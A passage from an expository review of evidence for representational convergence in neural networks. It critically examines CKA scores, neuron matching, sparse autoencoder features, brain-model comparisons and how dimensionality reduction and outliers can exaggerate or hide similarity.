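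The choice of layer makes an even larger difference. In the same study, CKA between trained models reaches 0.944 in the middle layers. It is 0.875 in the layers before a probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. The untrained average of 0.864 looks less high next to 0.944, but the untrained models' middle layers might also score differently from their average. A fair comparison would need trained and untrained scores for each layer.

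The study's other baseline is a puzzling CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, which converts each token into an initial list of numbers. Usama and Chang take this as confirmation that convergence emerges through learning, but their untrained models reached 0.864. An exact zero is also odd, because even unrelated representations usually score slightly higher. Usama and Chang took the activations at the last token of each problem. If every prompt ended with the same token, the embedding at that position would be identical for all 800 problems, and CKA would have no variation to compare.

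There is some evidence that design also matters among trained models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models that read text from left to right with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which lets each position draw on the words before and after it. The three left-to-right models had higher CKA with each other than with FLAN-T5, and this difference in design predicted CKA better than the training organisation or the data source did. This is only weak evidence against an account based on data alone, because one unusual model among four can produce the whole pattern, and mutual kNN did not separate the two groups. Design also tends to vary with training task and data, and the paper does not determine which of them caused the difference.

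### The same data in a different order

In the derivation for contrastive learners, two networks that fit the same frequencies perfectly have the same table of similarities regardless of how they were trained, but this may not hold in real training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then went through an identical final phase on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

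Mutlu defined a difference score as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so 0 means complete agreement. He counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard during the first 10,000 updates of the final phase. Their average difference score at that point was 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3% of the test digits. In a separate run with five pairs, the final phase lasted 50,000 updates and ended with a difference score of 0.190. Mutlu doesn't claim that the networks were moving further apart, because five pairs are too few to establish that, but they clearly weren't converging.

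To check whether learning separate groups of digits was unusually disruptive, Mutlu ran a version in which both early phases contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. The matched networks still had an average difference score of 0.162. Replacing the networks' activation function with one that lets inactive units continue to learn reduced the difference after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. This suggests that part of the difference persists because some units stop learning, though the comparison again involved only five pairs.

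Shared data and shared starting weights are therefore not enough to give two networks the same representations, at least in this small setting. But a difference score of 0.139 means an average CKA of 0.861, which many studies would report as strong similarity. The difference also had little effect on how useful the representations were. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on the frozen activations with 500 examples of each digit, the two histories gave practically equal accuracy. With 50 examples of each, the average gap was 0.58 percentage points.

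The experiment would be easier to interpret with a reseed ceiling, the similarity of two networks that differ only in their random seed. Mutlu fixed the starting weights and the sequence of examples, so an exact repeat should give the same network and a difference score of zero. Zero is too strict a standard for judging the score of 0.139. If shuffling the examples within each early phase also gave 0.139, reversing the order of the phases would have had no special effect.

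### Pictures from different sources

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) kept the network design fixed and varied the kind of picture it learned from. They used DINOv3, a family of image networks from Meta that learn without labels. They trained three copies of one 300-million-parameter version from scratch, each on 10 million pictures for the same number of steps. One copy learned from "human-centric" pictures from public Instagram posts, street views and the ImageNet collection. Another learned from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells.

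These training sets differ in who or what took the pictures, from what distance and for what purpose. Comparing the three networks with each other would therefore test whether they converge across sources, but Raugel and colleagues instead measured how closely each one resembled the human brain.

Brains are an attractive control because they are not trained on a web corpus. Huh and colleagues cite similarity between networks and brains as support for convergence, and suggest that this similarity may come from shared constraints of task and data. Raugel and colleagues' main experiments used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 10,000 natural scenes. For each small region of the brain, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict the measured response. They then correlated the predictions with the responses to pictures that they had not used for fitting.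 The average correlation is the encoding score.

The type of training picture affected how closely the networks resembled the brain, and the largest networks trained on the most human-centric pictures scored highest. The three networks trained on different sources had the same design and the same number of training pictures, so neither factor can explain the differences between them. The result suggests that how brain-like an image network becomes depends partly on the source of its training pictures.

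A proponent of convergence can reply that a network trained on microscope images of cells could not have learned about cows. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument requires data that capture everything, and microscope images capture very little of what people see. Similarity should then be highest between systems whose data cover the same parts of the world, which is roughly what Raugel and colleagues found.

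The choice of test pictures also favours the human-centric network. The scenes that people viewed in the scanner came from COCO, a collection of photographs from Flickr, so this network was tested on the kind of picture it had learned from. A satellite network might have learned much about edges, textures and spatial layout and still respond erratically to a photograph of a kitchen. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that training also affects how well similarity results carry over to other test pictures. The pattern of similarities among networks that learn without labels carried over better than the pattern among image classifiers or among models trained on pictures with text. DINOv3 learns without labels, which is mildly reassuring, but the finding concerns similarity between networks and may not hold for comparisons with brains.

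The brain is also not fully independent of the photographs used to train networks. People take pictures at eye level, of things that interest them, and put those things near the middle. A network trained on Instagram posts may therefore learn human viewing habits. The person in the scanner has never seen any of the network's training pictures, so shared images can't explain the resemblance, but it could still arise because human viewing habits shaped those pictures.

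Some of the resemblance doesn't come from training. The largest DINOv3 network had an average encoding score of 0.03 with random weights and 0.09 after training, so a third of the final score was present before training. These averages cover many brain regions and noisy recordings, so a low value needn't mean that the resemblance is slight. In the best region the correlation was 0.45. Network size made little difference compared with training, as the average was 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.

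### Language models and brains

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans of people who were reading, listening or watching. It concludes that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. Several of the studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better, as the platonic hypothesis would predict.

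The main confound is the number of units. Of the 25 studies, 22 fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain, much as Raugel and colleagues did. Larger models usually have wider layers, which give the map more units to combine and so more ways to find a match. Testing on new inputs limits this advantage but may not remove it. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for width, the benefit of size shrank or reversed, and the part of the match that only training could explain may have become smaller in larger models. This is much stronger evidence against the scaling claim than against the claim that training produces any similarity at all.

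Other controls left some similarity. Merlin and Toneva still found a match in the brain's language regions after removing what they could attribute to information about individual words and the models' skill at predicting the next word. Oota and colleagues found that particular linguistic properties contributed to the match. Layer width alone could hardly explain why a model and a brain would share these properties. The effects of further training are less consistent. One study found that models trained to follow instructions matched brains 6% better on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

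Text also depends more on human brains than photographs do. People wrote nearly all of the text that these models learned from, and the people whose brains were scanned use the same language. A property of language that exists only because of how people speak would appear in both the text and the brains. A match between a language model and a brain could therefore be real, learned and unrelated to Common Crawl's filters, but still show only that the model had learned human language from humans.

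According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, were enough for a nearly maximal match with brain activity. Models trained on billions of words predicted text more accurately but matched brain activity no better. The match therefore seems unlikely to depend on quirks found only in a web-sized corpus. But if it stops improving after 100 million words, these brain comparisons provide little support for the idea that larger models trained on more data continue to approach a common representation.

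## Do matching neurons show convergence or a wide search?

CKA and the brain comparisons score many units at once. Huh and colleagues also cite single units, the "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in different vision models. Nobody knows in advance which units correspond, so researchers search for pairs, sometimes among more than a million candidates, and a wide enough search finds a plausible partner for almost any unit. A match seems harder to explain away than a similarity score because anyone can look at the pictures that activate the two units and see that both respond to, say, dogs' noses, but a wide search could still have produced it.

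### How researchers pair units

The usual method of matching neurons dates from the 2015 study that introduced the term "convergent learning". Li and colleagues showed two networks the same photographs and calculated the correlation between each unit in a layer of the first network and each unit in the same layer of the second. A correlation of 1 means that the two units' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, even if their averages and scales differ.

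They then paired the units in two ways. Best-partner matching pairs each unit in the first network with the unit in the second that it correlates with most, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each unit a different partner, with the pairs selected to maximise the total correlation.

Best-partner matching can overstate how similar two networks are. Suppose network A has three units that respond to faces and one that responds to wheels, while network B has one unit each for faces, wheels, grass and lettering. Units that respond to the same thing have a correlation of 0.9, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.1. Under best-partner matching, all three of A's face units pair with B's only face unit, and the average correlation is 0.9. Under one-to-one matching, two of them have to pair with B's grass and lettering units, and the average falls to 0.5. The 0.9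 average doesn't reflect A's lack of units for grass and lettering. If we start from B's units instead, best-partner matching also gives 0.5.

One-to-one matching can underestimate how similar two networks are, though. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing, such as six for faces in one and five in the other. Matching then pairs the sixth face unit with an almost unrelated one, although both networks represent faces.

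Later studies often keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best partner. This mutual rule drops A's spare face units, but it sets no minimum correlation. Suppose the correlations between two networks of $N$ units each were independent random numbers. A pair would qualify if its correlation were the largest of the $2N-1$ that involve either unit, which has a probability of $1/(2N-1)$. About $N/2$ of the $N^2$ pairs would qualify, so about half of the units in each network would have a mutual partner by chance. Real correlations aren't independent, so researchers have to measure the chance level for this rule.

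### What luck alone would find

Suppose a unit in one network has no real counterpart in the other. Over a limited number of inputs, its correlation $r$ with each unrelated unit will still differ a little from zero, and the search keeps the largest. A transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher makes it easy to estimate how large that is. The quantity

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

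roughly follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of independent inputs. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For 10,000 draws the figure is 3.9, and for a million it is 4.9. Converting back to $r$ gives the best correlation to expect by luck:

| Independent inputs | Best of 100 units | Best of 10,000 units | Best of 1,000,000 units |
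|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.6 is therefore not evidence of a real match if it comes from searching a million units with 50 inputs, because luck alone could produce it. With 1,000 inputs, luck would almost never do so. These figures are for finding the best match for a single unit. If a researcher picks the best pair from all possible pairs between two networks of a million units each, luck alone gives a correlation of nearly 0.8 with 50 inputs. Searching over layers as well as units adds more candidates.

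The inputs also have to be independent, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not. A unit that responds to legal language stays active for a whole paragraph, so a hundred tokens from one contract are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Suppose that each unit's activation at one token has a correlation of $\varphi$ with its activation at the next, and that this dependence fades steadily with distance. Then $n$ tokens are worth only about

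$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}$$

independent ones. With $\varphi=0.9$, 1,000 tokens are worth about 105, and the best correlation to expect by luck among a million units rises from 0.15 to 0.45. Video has the same problem. A thousand frames may be 40 seconds of film and show only a few scenes. So do photographs when researchers count every position in the picture as a separate input, as Li and colleagues did. Their first layer had 55 × 55 positions, or 3,025 per photograph, and a clear sky can fill hundreds of them with nearly identical values.

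The table also assumes bell-shaped activations, and chance matches are more common among units that rarely fire. If every unit fired on just one of 1,000 inputs, about 1,000 of a million unrelated candidates would fire on the same input as a given unit and correlate with it perfectly. The best protection is to use many inputs and to repeat the whole search on real activations after breaking the correspondence between the networks.

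### How many units match

Li and colleagues compared each unit with at most 384 candidates in the layers they matched, and they used a very large number of photographs, so luck can't account for correlations above 0.5. But 17% of units in the first layer had no partner that good, rising to 37% in the second, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then falling to 75% in the fifth, even though the networks differed only in their starting weights. Some of these units may still have counterparts spread over several units. In the first layer, Li and colleagues could predict a unit in one network fairly well from an average of 4.7 units in the other.

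The numbers are lower for language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. The study correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens of text, then repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer as a baseline. It called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four copies, was more than 0.5 above this baseline.

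In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with identical designs and data to maximize the chance of finding universal neurons, so they regard these figures as a rough upper bound for models that differ more.

The baseline is strict enough to exclude some neurons with good partners. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 fails if random mixtures reach 0.35. The neurons that pass are unlikely to have matched by chance. When one had a close partner in one copy, it usually had nearly as close a partner in the others, and the gap between its best and worst correlations across the four copies averaged 0.105. The most similar neurons also tended to lie at similar depths, although the search treated all layers equally.

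*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which introduced the term, looked for matches among networks of different designs, five that analyse images and three that generate them. Using 1,600 generated pictures and a looser mutual rule, under which each unit only had to be among the other's five best partners, it typically found about 50 shared concepts. The study presents this as evidence that some visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world". But four of the five analysing networks and two of the three generators learned from ImageNet, so the matches held across different designs and training tasks while the data source mostly stayed the same. Fifty is also hard to interpret without the total number of units searched.

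Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of Rosetta neurons changes with model size. They matched neurons between language models from four families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens of text. The number of Rosetta neurons, counted as mutual best partners, grew as $x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the number of neurons per model and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest models had two million neurons, 50 times as many as the smallest, which had 40,000. For that increase, the formula implies 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest models. Vision models followed a similar pattern.

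Larger models have more units in common, but an even larger number of units without a counterpart. This only partly supports Huh and colleagues' expectation that larger models are more alike.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as competition for neurons. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so it gives the most useful features their own neurons and mixes the rest. If the usefulness of the $r$-th most useful feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, the number of features with their own neuron grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Two networks match on the features that have their own neurons and mix the others differently. This explanation assumes that the networks rank features similarly because they learned from comparable data. It is therefore compatible with the data explanation, under which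 two networks give a neuron to the same feature because that feature is common in their shared sources.

The matches pass a test for chance. Untrained networks had very few, and the number didn't grow with network size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the token positions in one of two trained models, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained. That is far fewer than half of the units, probably because a few units with extreme activations were the best partner of many others. The shuffle test is slightly too lenient because it moves each token separately, which also destroys the dependence between neighbouring tokens. The 10 million tokens then behave like 10 million independent inputs. Shuffling whole documents would preserve most of that dependence.

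### Do autoencoder features match better?

Single neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, since many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i e_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $e_i$ is its direction, the pattern it adds to the activations. Researchers compare two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions. If autoencoders found the features that a network really uses, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same features.

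Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The two saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its match in the other autoencoder was at least 0.7, both for its direction and for the weights that detect it. Only 42% of the features met this threshold, and the figure was 30% for a larger autoencoder on Meta's Llama 3 8B. When nine autoencoders were compared, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

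Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching, which can be too strict, but best-partner matching gave almost the same share of matching features. The type of autoencoder matters more. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose also note that earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common. Those autoencoders were smaller and used a different activation function.

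These figures also limit what we can learn from autoencoders about convergence between networks. Paulo and Belrose used the same language model throughout, so the representations were identical, yet autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. A similar match rate between two different models would therefore be no evidence that the models differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This figure is higher partly because the model was different and the autoencoders were smaller, and partly because the criterion was looser, comparing only the features' directions. The cosine threshold of 0.7 is still far above what chance would produce if directions were spread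 evenly over the layer's 768 dimensions. In that case, the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14.

Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features were more often about surface details, such as a particular string of letters. They rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every autoencoder. Two autoencoders can thus cover the same space with different features. Li and colleagues had found the same in image networks, where groups of units spanned similar small spaces without matching one to one. In such cases, feature matching underestimates how similar the representations are.

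A feature can also be easy to interpret without having been learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how interpretable a feature is can't be used to distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some of their parts frozen at random values came close to fully trained ones. A researcher who finds interpretable features in two language models therefore also needs to know how many such features, and how many matches between them, the same method finds in untrained models.

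*SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary of features for several language models. This avoids disagreement between separate autoencoders, but requiring the models to share a dictionary will itself produce some shared features. Training the same dictionary on mismatched texts would show how many features are shared for this reason.

### How top examples mislead

Researchers commonly judge what a unit responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so two units with similar top examples appear to represent the same concept. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the concept a unit appears to represent can depend on which dataset the inputs come from.

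Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from novels described people pulling documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of something. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing interpretation of the neuron, but each dataset suggested a different one.

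Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested randomly chosen neurons on four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, compared with 14% of the random selections. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

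BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. This can also make two unrelated units in different networks look alike. If both networks group questions about songs together, and that group happens to lie at the extreme for both units, the top ten questions for each unit will be about songs. Those ten are 0.006% of the 164,246 examples, so the units could behave quite differently on nearly all the others.

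Some patterns do carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. For 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the trend went the same way in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. If the trends in the two datasets were unrelated, their separate figures imply that only about 3.1% of pairs would match. The neurons therefore seem to have some general meaning, but top examples from a single dataset are a poor way to find it.

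A more varied corpus helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that consistent behaviour is more meaningful when the top examples come from several kinds of text, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron fires most strongly in only one kind. It also helps to show failures, as Li and colleagues did when they printed the eight worst matches in each layer next to the eight best, so readers could see that some units had no counterpart.

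### When is a match convincing?

Proponents can reply that some matches pass much stricter tests than being found by a search. The simplest test is to choose each neuron's partner using one set of inputs, then measure the pair's correlation on another set. If a correlation of 0.6 on the first set was due to luck, it should fall close to zero on the second.

Dravid and colleagues ran a similar check with a different corpus. Using only the Pile, they chose a Rosetta neuron in a Pythia model that seemed to respond to JavaScript. They then ranked functions in CodeSearchNet, a collection of code in six programming languages, by how strongly each activated this neuron. Labeling the top-ranked functions as JavaScript gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, and a random selection scored 0.06.

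This rules out the BERT illusion for this neuron, but it is only one neuron, and the researchers picked it because it responded so strongly. The Pile and CodeSearchNet also both contain code from GitHub, so their sources are not fully separate.

Interventions are another way to test a match. *Rosetta Neurons* set target activations for matched units in an image generator, then adjusted the generator's input until the units came close to those targets. This removed the beer from a glass and the food from a plate. These edits are better evidence than similar-looking examples, but adjusting the input also changes other units, and any of them could have contributed to the result. *Rosetta Neurons* also warns that correlations can mislead. Two matched units that seemed to respond to a dog's tongue were active where the tongue would normally be, even in a picture with no tongue visible.

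*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) removed universal neurons from five GPT-2 models and found that this significantly worsened predictions, so the models clearly use these neurons. More than 80% of such neurons also remained universal at later stages of training. But Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing any neuron with large weights may do damage. To show that universality matters, researchers need to find that removing universal neurons does more damage than removing equally influential neurons without a match. Interventions on mixtures of neurons need extra care, because *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that they can create an interpretability illusion.

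A small set of shared features could still account for much of a network's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues found that silencing stable autoencoder features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than silencing unstable ones, even though they silenced four times as many unstable features because these are active less often. However, they compared autoencoders on one network, not different networks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", so even autoencoders that work equally well may find different features.

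The same approach would work between networks. A researcher could silence the 1,253 universal neurons in one GPT-2 and compare the damage with that from silencing 1,253 unmatched neurons in the same layers with similar weights and activity. She could then silence the universal neurons' partners in a second model, preferably one trained on text from a different source, and check on new text whether both models get worse at predicting the same words. A stricter test is to replace each partner's activation in the second model with that of its match in the first, after adjusting the scale. If the second model still predicts well, but does much worse when the activations come from randomly chosen neurons, the matched neurons do the same job in both models.

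## How can dimensionality reduction exaggerate similarity?

Comparing whole layers avoids the search for matching neurons, but a few directions out of thousands can still determine the result. Some methods discard the other directions before comparing layers. CKA keeps all the directions but gives most of them very little weight.

### What principal component analysis keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common way to reduce a layer's dimensionality. It treats each input as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. After centering the points, it finds the direction in which they are most spread out, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher then keeps each input's position along the first few components and discards the rest.

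In the example with three photographs, network A puts the dog at (2, 1), the cat at (1, −1) and the truck at (−3, 0). The first principal component runs almost exactly along unit 1 and accounts for 88% of the variance. If we keep only this component, the distance between the cat and the truck hardly changes, from 4.1 to 3.9, but the distance between the dog and the cat falls from 2.2 to 1.2. This does little harm if the network's task is to tell animals from vehicles, but if the task is to tell dogs from cats, we have discarded the more useful component. PCA uses only the activations, so it doesn't account for later layers, which may multiply a small difference by a large weight.

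### One direction can decide a CKA score

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, write CKA in terms of principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of one network along its $i$-th component and $u_i$ the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ be the same quantities for the other network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

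The term $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ is 1 if two components arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are unrelated. CKA multiplies this term by the variances of both components, so a matching pair gets a hundred times the weight if both variances are ten times larger.

Suppose that two networks each represent inputs in 100 directions. One direction is the same in both, and the other 99, each with a variance of 1, are unrelated. Suppose also that there are unlimited inputs, so chance plays no part. If the shared direction has a variance of 100, CKA is $100^2/(100^2+99)=10{,}000/10{,}099$, or 0.99. Smaller variances give lower scores:

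| Variance of the shared direction | Share of each network's variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 23% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.99 |

In every row, the networks share one direction out of 100. CKA can still reach 0.90 when more than three quarters of the variance in each network is unrelated to the other network.

The same weighting can hide similarity. If the 99 small directions were identical and the large one unrelated, CKA would be 99/10,099, or 0.01.

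Mutual kNN is less sensitive to the shared direction in this example. Many inputs lie close together along that direction, so the 99 unrelated directions determine which of them are nearest. With 1,000 inputs and $k=10$, the two networks would share only a few per cent of their neighbours, compared with 1% by chance, even when CKA is 0.99. Shi and colleagues derive a related result for distances. When unrelated differences between two sets of distances are small relative to the overall spread of the distances, they lower CKA by only about half the square of the ratio of the differences to the spread. Differences a tenth as large as the spread therefore lower CKA by about 0.005, but may still change which inputs are neighbours.

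### What fills a dominant direction

Many trivial properties could produce a large shared direction. The brightness of a photograph affects every pixel, so it can affect many units at once. In text, sentence length and token position could also produce such a direction. Two networks may both represent one of these properties strongly without being similar in any other way.

A single extreme input can have the same effect. Two unrelated networks that represent 1,000 inputs in 100 directions of equal variance have a CKA of about 0.1, the chance level for this many inputs. If the same input lies 30 times the usual distance from the center in both networks, in a direction that no other input uses, CKA rises to 0.99, even though their representations of the other 999 inputs are still unrelated. An extreme input can also hide similarity. If two networks have identical representations except that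 one input lies this far out in only one of them, their CKA is about 0.13 instead of 1.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that use only the order of distances. It compares each set of representations with a copy in which 2% of the inputs have moved, and argues that a reliable score should stay close to 1. The proportion of outliers limits how much they can affect the proposed measures, however far away they lie.

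Extreme inputs also occur in real networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) calculated CKA between every pair of layers within the same image classifier. In wide or deep classifiers, a long run of layers had highly similar representations, which they called the block structure. It appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, so smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data. Inside the block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance and carried over from each layer to the next. When the researchers removed this component before calculating CKA, the block nearly disappeared.

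Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images. Most test images lay near zero along it, but some lay orders of magnitude further out than the median. These extreme images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another network of the same design trained from a different random seed. A plain blue picture activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white one had much less effect. When the researchers left out the most extreme 10% of the images, the block vanished in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

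The block structure is a similarity between layers of one network, so it doesn't show that dominant directions make separate networks look alike. In these experiments, the dominant directions instead hid similarity between separate networks. Networks trained from different seeds had different dominant images, and CKA between their corresponding layers was low. When the researchers trained networks with a penalty on any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance, the block structure disappeared and networks from different seeds became more similar. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy, which rose from 74.0% to 75.2% in a 224-layer network trained on CIFAR-100.

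Dominant directions are more likely to exaggerate similarity when the networks' design or the input format makes those directions the same in every network. This may happen in language models. Timkey and van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that one to three dimensions often dominate the distances between words in models such as BERT and GPT-2. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues describe individual activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. These tend to occur in a few fixed dimensions and at particular tokens, especially the first in a text.

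If a researcher compares two such models using every token of every text, the first tokens will lie far from the rest in both. This contrast alone could produce a high CKA, even if the models represented the words differently. Using only the last token of each text largely avoids this problem, though other properties, such as text length, could still dominate the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues studied only image networks, so it is unclear how far their explanation of the block structure applies to language models.

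### Cut-offs that change the answer

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the directions along which each layer's activations vary least before comparing two layers. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, recommend keeping enough principal components to account for 99% of each layer's variance, because many of the discarded directions are mostly noise. The method then finds the linear combinations of the kept directions that correlate best between the two networks. Unlike CKA, it gives each pair of combinations equal weight when it averages their correlations.

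In the example with a shared direction of variance 100, the SVCCA score depends almost entirely on the cut-off. Keeping 99% of the variance means keeping 99 of the 100 directions. Only one of them correlates with anything in the other network, so the score is 1/99, or about 0.01. Keeping only 50% of the variance leaves just the shared direction, so the score is 1. CKA for the same networks is 0.99.

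SVCCA can exaggerate similarity even with the usual 99% cut-off if one shared direction has enough variance. If that direction has a variance of 10,000, it accounts for just over 99% of the total, so SVCCA discards the other 99 directions and gives a score of 1. An outlier dimension in a language model could have this effect. Researchers can check for it by reporting how many directions remain and repeating the comparison with several cut-offs.

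### Similar maps from unrelated networks

Researchers also use dimensionality reduction to visualise representations. Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place each input on a two-dimensional map and are designed to keep neighbours close together. Similar clusters in two networks' maps can look like convincing evidence of convergence.

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson showed that the sizes of clusters in a t-SNE map and the distances between them may mean nothing. With some settings, t-SNE produced apparent clusters from random noise. The layout also depends on where the points start, so starting two maps from the same positions can make them look more alike.

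Even if the clusters are real, they may show only that the networks perform the same task. Suppose two classifiers each separate 10,000 photographs into ten equal categories. Both maps will have ten clusters, but the arrangement of photographs within each cluster may be unrelated between the networks. In that case, mutual kNN with $k=10$ would be only about 0.01. Colouring the points by category emphasises the clusters, which makes the disagreement within them easier to miss.

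PCA can also produce patterns that seem meaningful but come from noise. Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (2023) that smooth data can have wave-shaped components even when nothing in the data oscillates. This matters when inputs come in order, like the frames of a film, and activations change gradually.

Suppose each unit's activation follows a random walk, changing by an independent random amount between frames. With many units and frames, the first principal component follows half a cycle of a cosine wave over time and the second follows a full cycle. They account for about 61% and 15% of the variance. Plotting one against the other produces an arc. Two unrelated networks would both produce this arc, and a researcher might mistake it for a shared representation of the film.

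CKA would also overstate the similarity, because it compares the same components. For two independent random walks with $d$ units each, CKA is roughly $1/(1+3.5/d)$, or 0.97 for 100 units. Adding more frames doesn't lower this score, because a longer random walk has components of the same shape. Real activations are bounded, so a long film with many scene changes should give a lower score, but a few seconds of film could still be misleading.

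### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Two networks given the same photographs can also look alike because some of the photographs resemble each other. Pictures of two ships on a blue sea have similar pixels, so almost any first layer, even one with random weights, will give them similar activations. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat this resemblance between photographs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*.

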